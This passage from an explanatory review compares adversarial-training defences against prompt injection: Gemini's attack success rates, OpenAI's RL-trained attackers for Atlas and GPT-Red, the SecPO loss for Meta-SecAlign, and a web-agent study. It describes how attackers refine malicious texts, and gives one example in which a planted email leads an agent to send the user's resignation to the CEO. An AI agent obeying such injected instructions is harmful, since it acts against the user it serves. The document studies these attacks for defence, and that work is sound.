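Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47% in attack success rate, which matches the average fall in percentage points. But an attacker can choose the best method, and TAP's success rate fell by 46 points for email and only 5 for the calendar. TAP's best attacks took 2,160 queries to find against Gemini 2.5, fewer than the 2,700 and 4,320 they took against Gemini 2.0.

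Training and testing used the same three search methods, so a method not used in training might succeed more often. The comparison between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 also doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the models differ in other ways. The researchers think that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may have made it easier to attack in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions well may also follow the attacker's instructions.

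In the calendar test, a warning in the prompt worked better than training the model. Telling Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information held TAP's success rate to 10.8%, and combining the warning with Gemini 2.5 lowered it to 6.2%. The warning could also stop users from sharing such information when they want to, and the researchers suspect that it works better against these simple one-step attacks than against longer ones.

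As evidence that Gemini 2.5 remained useful after adversarial training, the paper gives the model's score on a public leaderboard, where it matched other leading models. The paper reports no results for a version without the adversarial training, so a small loss in usefulness would not show up.

### Training against an attacker that learns

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described a similar process for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker writes a malicious text, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent, and uses the copy's reasoning and actions to revise the text several times before submitting it.

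This attacker could steer the agent through harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an email planted in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO instead. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on it and improves the surrounding safeguards. The company gave no success rates from before or after the update. It said prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

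In July 2026, OpenAI published measurements for a later system in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI trained an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for making a defender fail, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. This used about as much compute as a large training run for OpenAI's products. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

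In a copy of a 2025 attack competition, GPT-Red's success rate was below 4% against GPT-5.6, and the rate had fallen with each model generation. This was a new search, since GPT-Red could query each model and adapt to it, but GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks. The rate is also an average over attempts, and at 4% per attempt, an attacker making 17 independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

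The results also depended heavily on the attacks used. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack human competitors wrote for the 2025 competition. On sets the researchers kept out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks and all coding tasks, its success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of its failures may be grading errors.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) states in a summary of the project that the training did not affect the model's normal capabilities and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. The summary gives no figures for either claim.

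### A test with an unfamiliar attack

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test. The paper aims to improve Meta-SecAlign, an open model trained to ignore injected instructions. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported attack success rates below 10% with fixed attacks, but newer attacks that adapt to the model succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The researchers changed both the attacks and the loss used in training. For each training example, a search generated up to 240 candidate attacks and kept the strongest. The loss is a version of direct preference optimisation, the method that SAGE used for traffic. Let x be a clean input and x′ the same input with an injection. Y₁ is the response that serves the user, and Y₂ is the one that obeys the attacker. The new loss is

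−log σ( β·[ log( G(Y₁|x′)/G₀(Y₁|x) ) − log( G(Y₂|x′)/G₀(Y₂|x) ) ] )

G is the model in training and G₀ is the original model. The usual loss has x′ in all four places, so it compares G with G₀'s behaviour under attack, and that behaviour is what the training should change.

Suppose the original model is 20 times as likely to obey the attacker as the user when under attack. On the clean input, it is about 150 times as likely to give the response that serves the user. Partway through training, the new model is equally likely to give either response under attack. With β = 1, the usual loss is only 0.05, because the new model already does much better than the original did under attack. The new loss is about 5, so this example still strongly affects training.

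The researchers tested the result with three adaptive attacks that they had not used in training. Training against stronger attacks reduced attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss function reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and similar tasks for agents, the strongest attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks within 800 attempts, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Nine tests of ordinary usefulness showed no noticeable decline.

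This is the strongest result for adversarial training among these studies, because the tests used an unfamiliar attack, stated its budget and checked usefulness. However, the defence's developers ran the tests themselves, and Meta-SecAlign also looked strong until others attacked it.

### Better at resisting attacks, or better at the task?

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent to fill in forms on web pages simulated by a language model. They first trained the agent on tasks it could complete about half the time, then alternated between training the agent and training an adversary that could add one misleading notice to a page.

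| Test | Tasks completed before training | Tasks completed after training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Adversaries from training | 48.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi-K3, a large model not used in training | 23.0% | 30.7% |

After training, the agent completed more tasks under attack from Kimi-K3, the unfamiliar attacker, but it also completed more tasks without attacks. The attacks lowered its completion rate by about 52 percentage points before training and 51 after. Its completion rate under attack rose from 31% of its rate without attacks to 38%, a modest improvement in robustness.

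The first stage alone, which doesn't train the agent on any attack, raised completion against the adversaries from training to about 54%. The second stage also helps. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the final agent did almost as well under attack, but its completion rate without an attack was 4.7 points lower.

The study measures whether the agent finished the user's task. An agent that stops halfway and one that presses a forbidden button both count as failures, so the results don't show how often an attack caused a harmful action. The researchers also didn't check that each task was still possible after the attack, and all attacked runs took place in the simulator.

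### Why repairs fail to transfer

Part of the problem is that the training attacks are too narrow. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, models trained against an attacker that kept learning were more robust on new tests than models trained against a fixed one. An attacker trained against a single defender tended to settle on a few kinds of attack, which would have made poor training data. Chen and colleagues also got better results by training on stronger attacks.

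Training against more attacks doesn't always produce a general defence, though. Over nine rounds, KataGo faced many versions of the cyclic attack that a human player would see as only slightly different. It learned to beat each version without learning to recognise the threat common to all of them. Tseng and colleagues found that producing new adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so the supply of new attacks limited what KataGo could learn.

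There is weaker evidence that particular architectures are to blame. The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks aren't the sole cause of the weakness in Go. A more likely cause is self-play, in which a program practises only against an opponent that shares its blind spots.

Shi and colleagues say the root problem in language models is that they fail to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Meta-SecAlign labels untrusted text as a separate kind of message, and attackers still got past it. But Chen and colleagues reduced attack success severalfold by changing only the loss, so at least part of that vulnerability came from the training rather than the architecture.

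Raising the cost of finding an attack helps less when the attacker can reuse it. In Go, a developer can add a new attack to the next round of training, but anyone who has learned it can keep beating the old version. The attacks on Gemini had to work across many users' conversations, so one successful text could work on many inboxes. If the cost of finding that text rose from $10 to $10,000 and the attacker sent it to a million people, the search would still cost one cent per target. A higher search cost protects users better when each target needs a new search, or when the developer finds and blocks the attack before it spreads.
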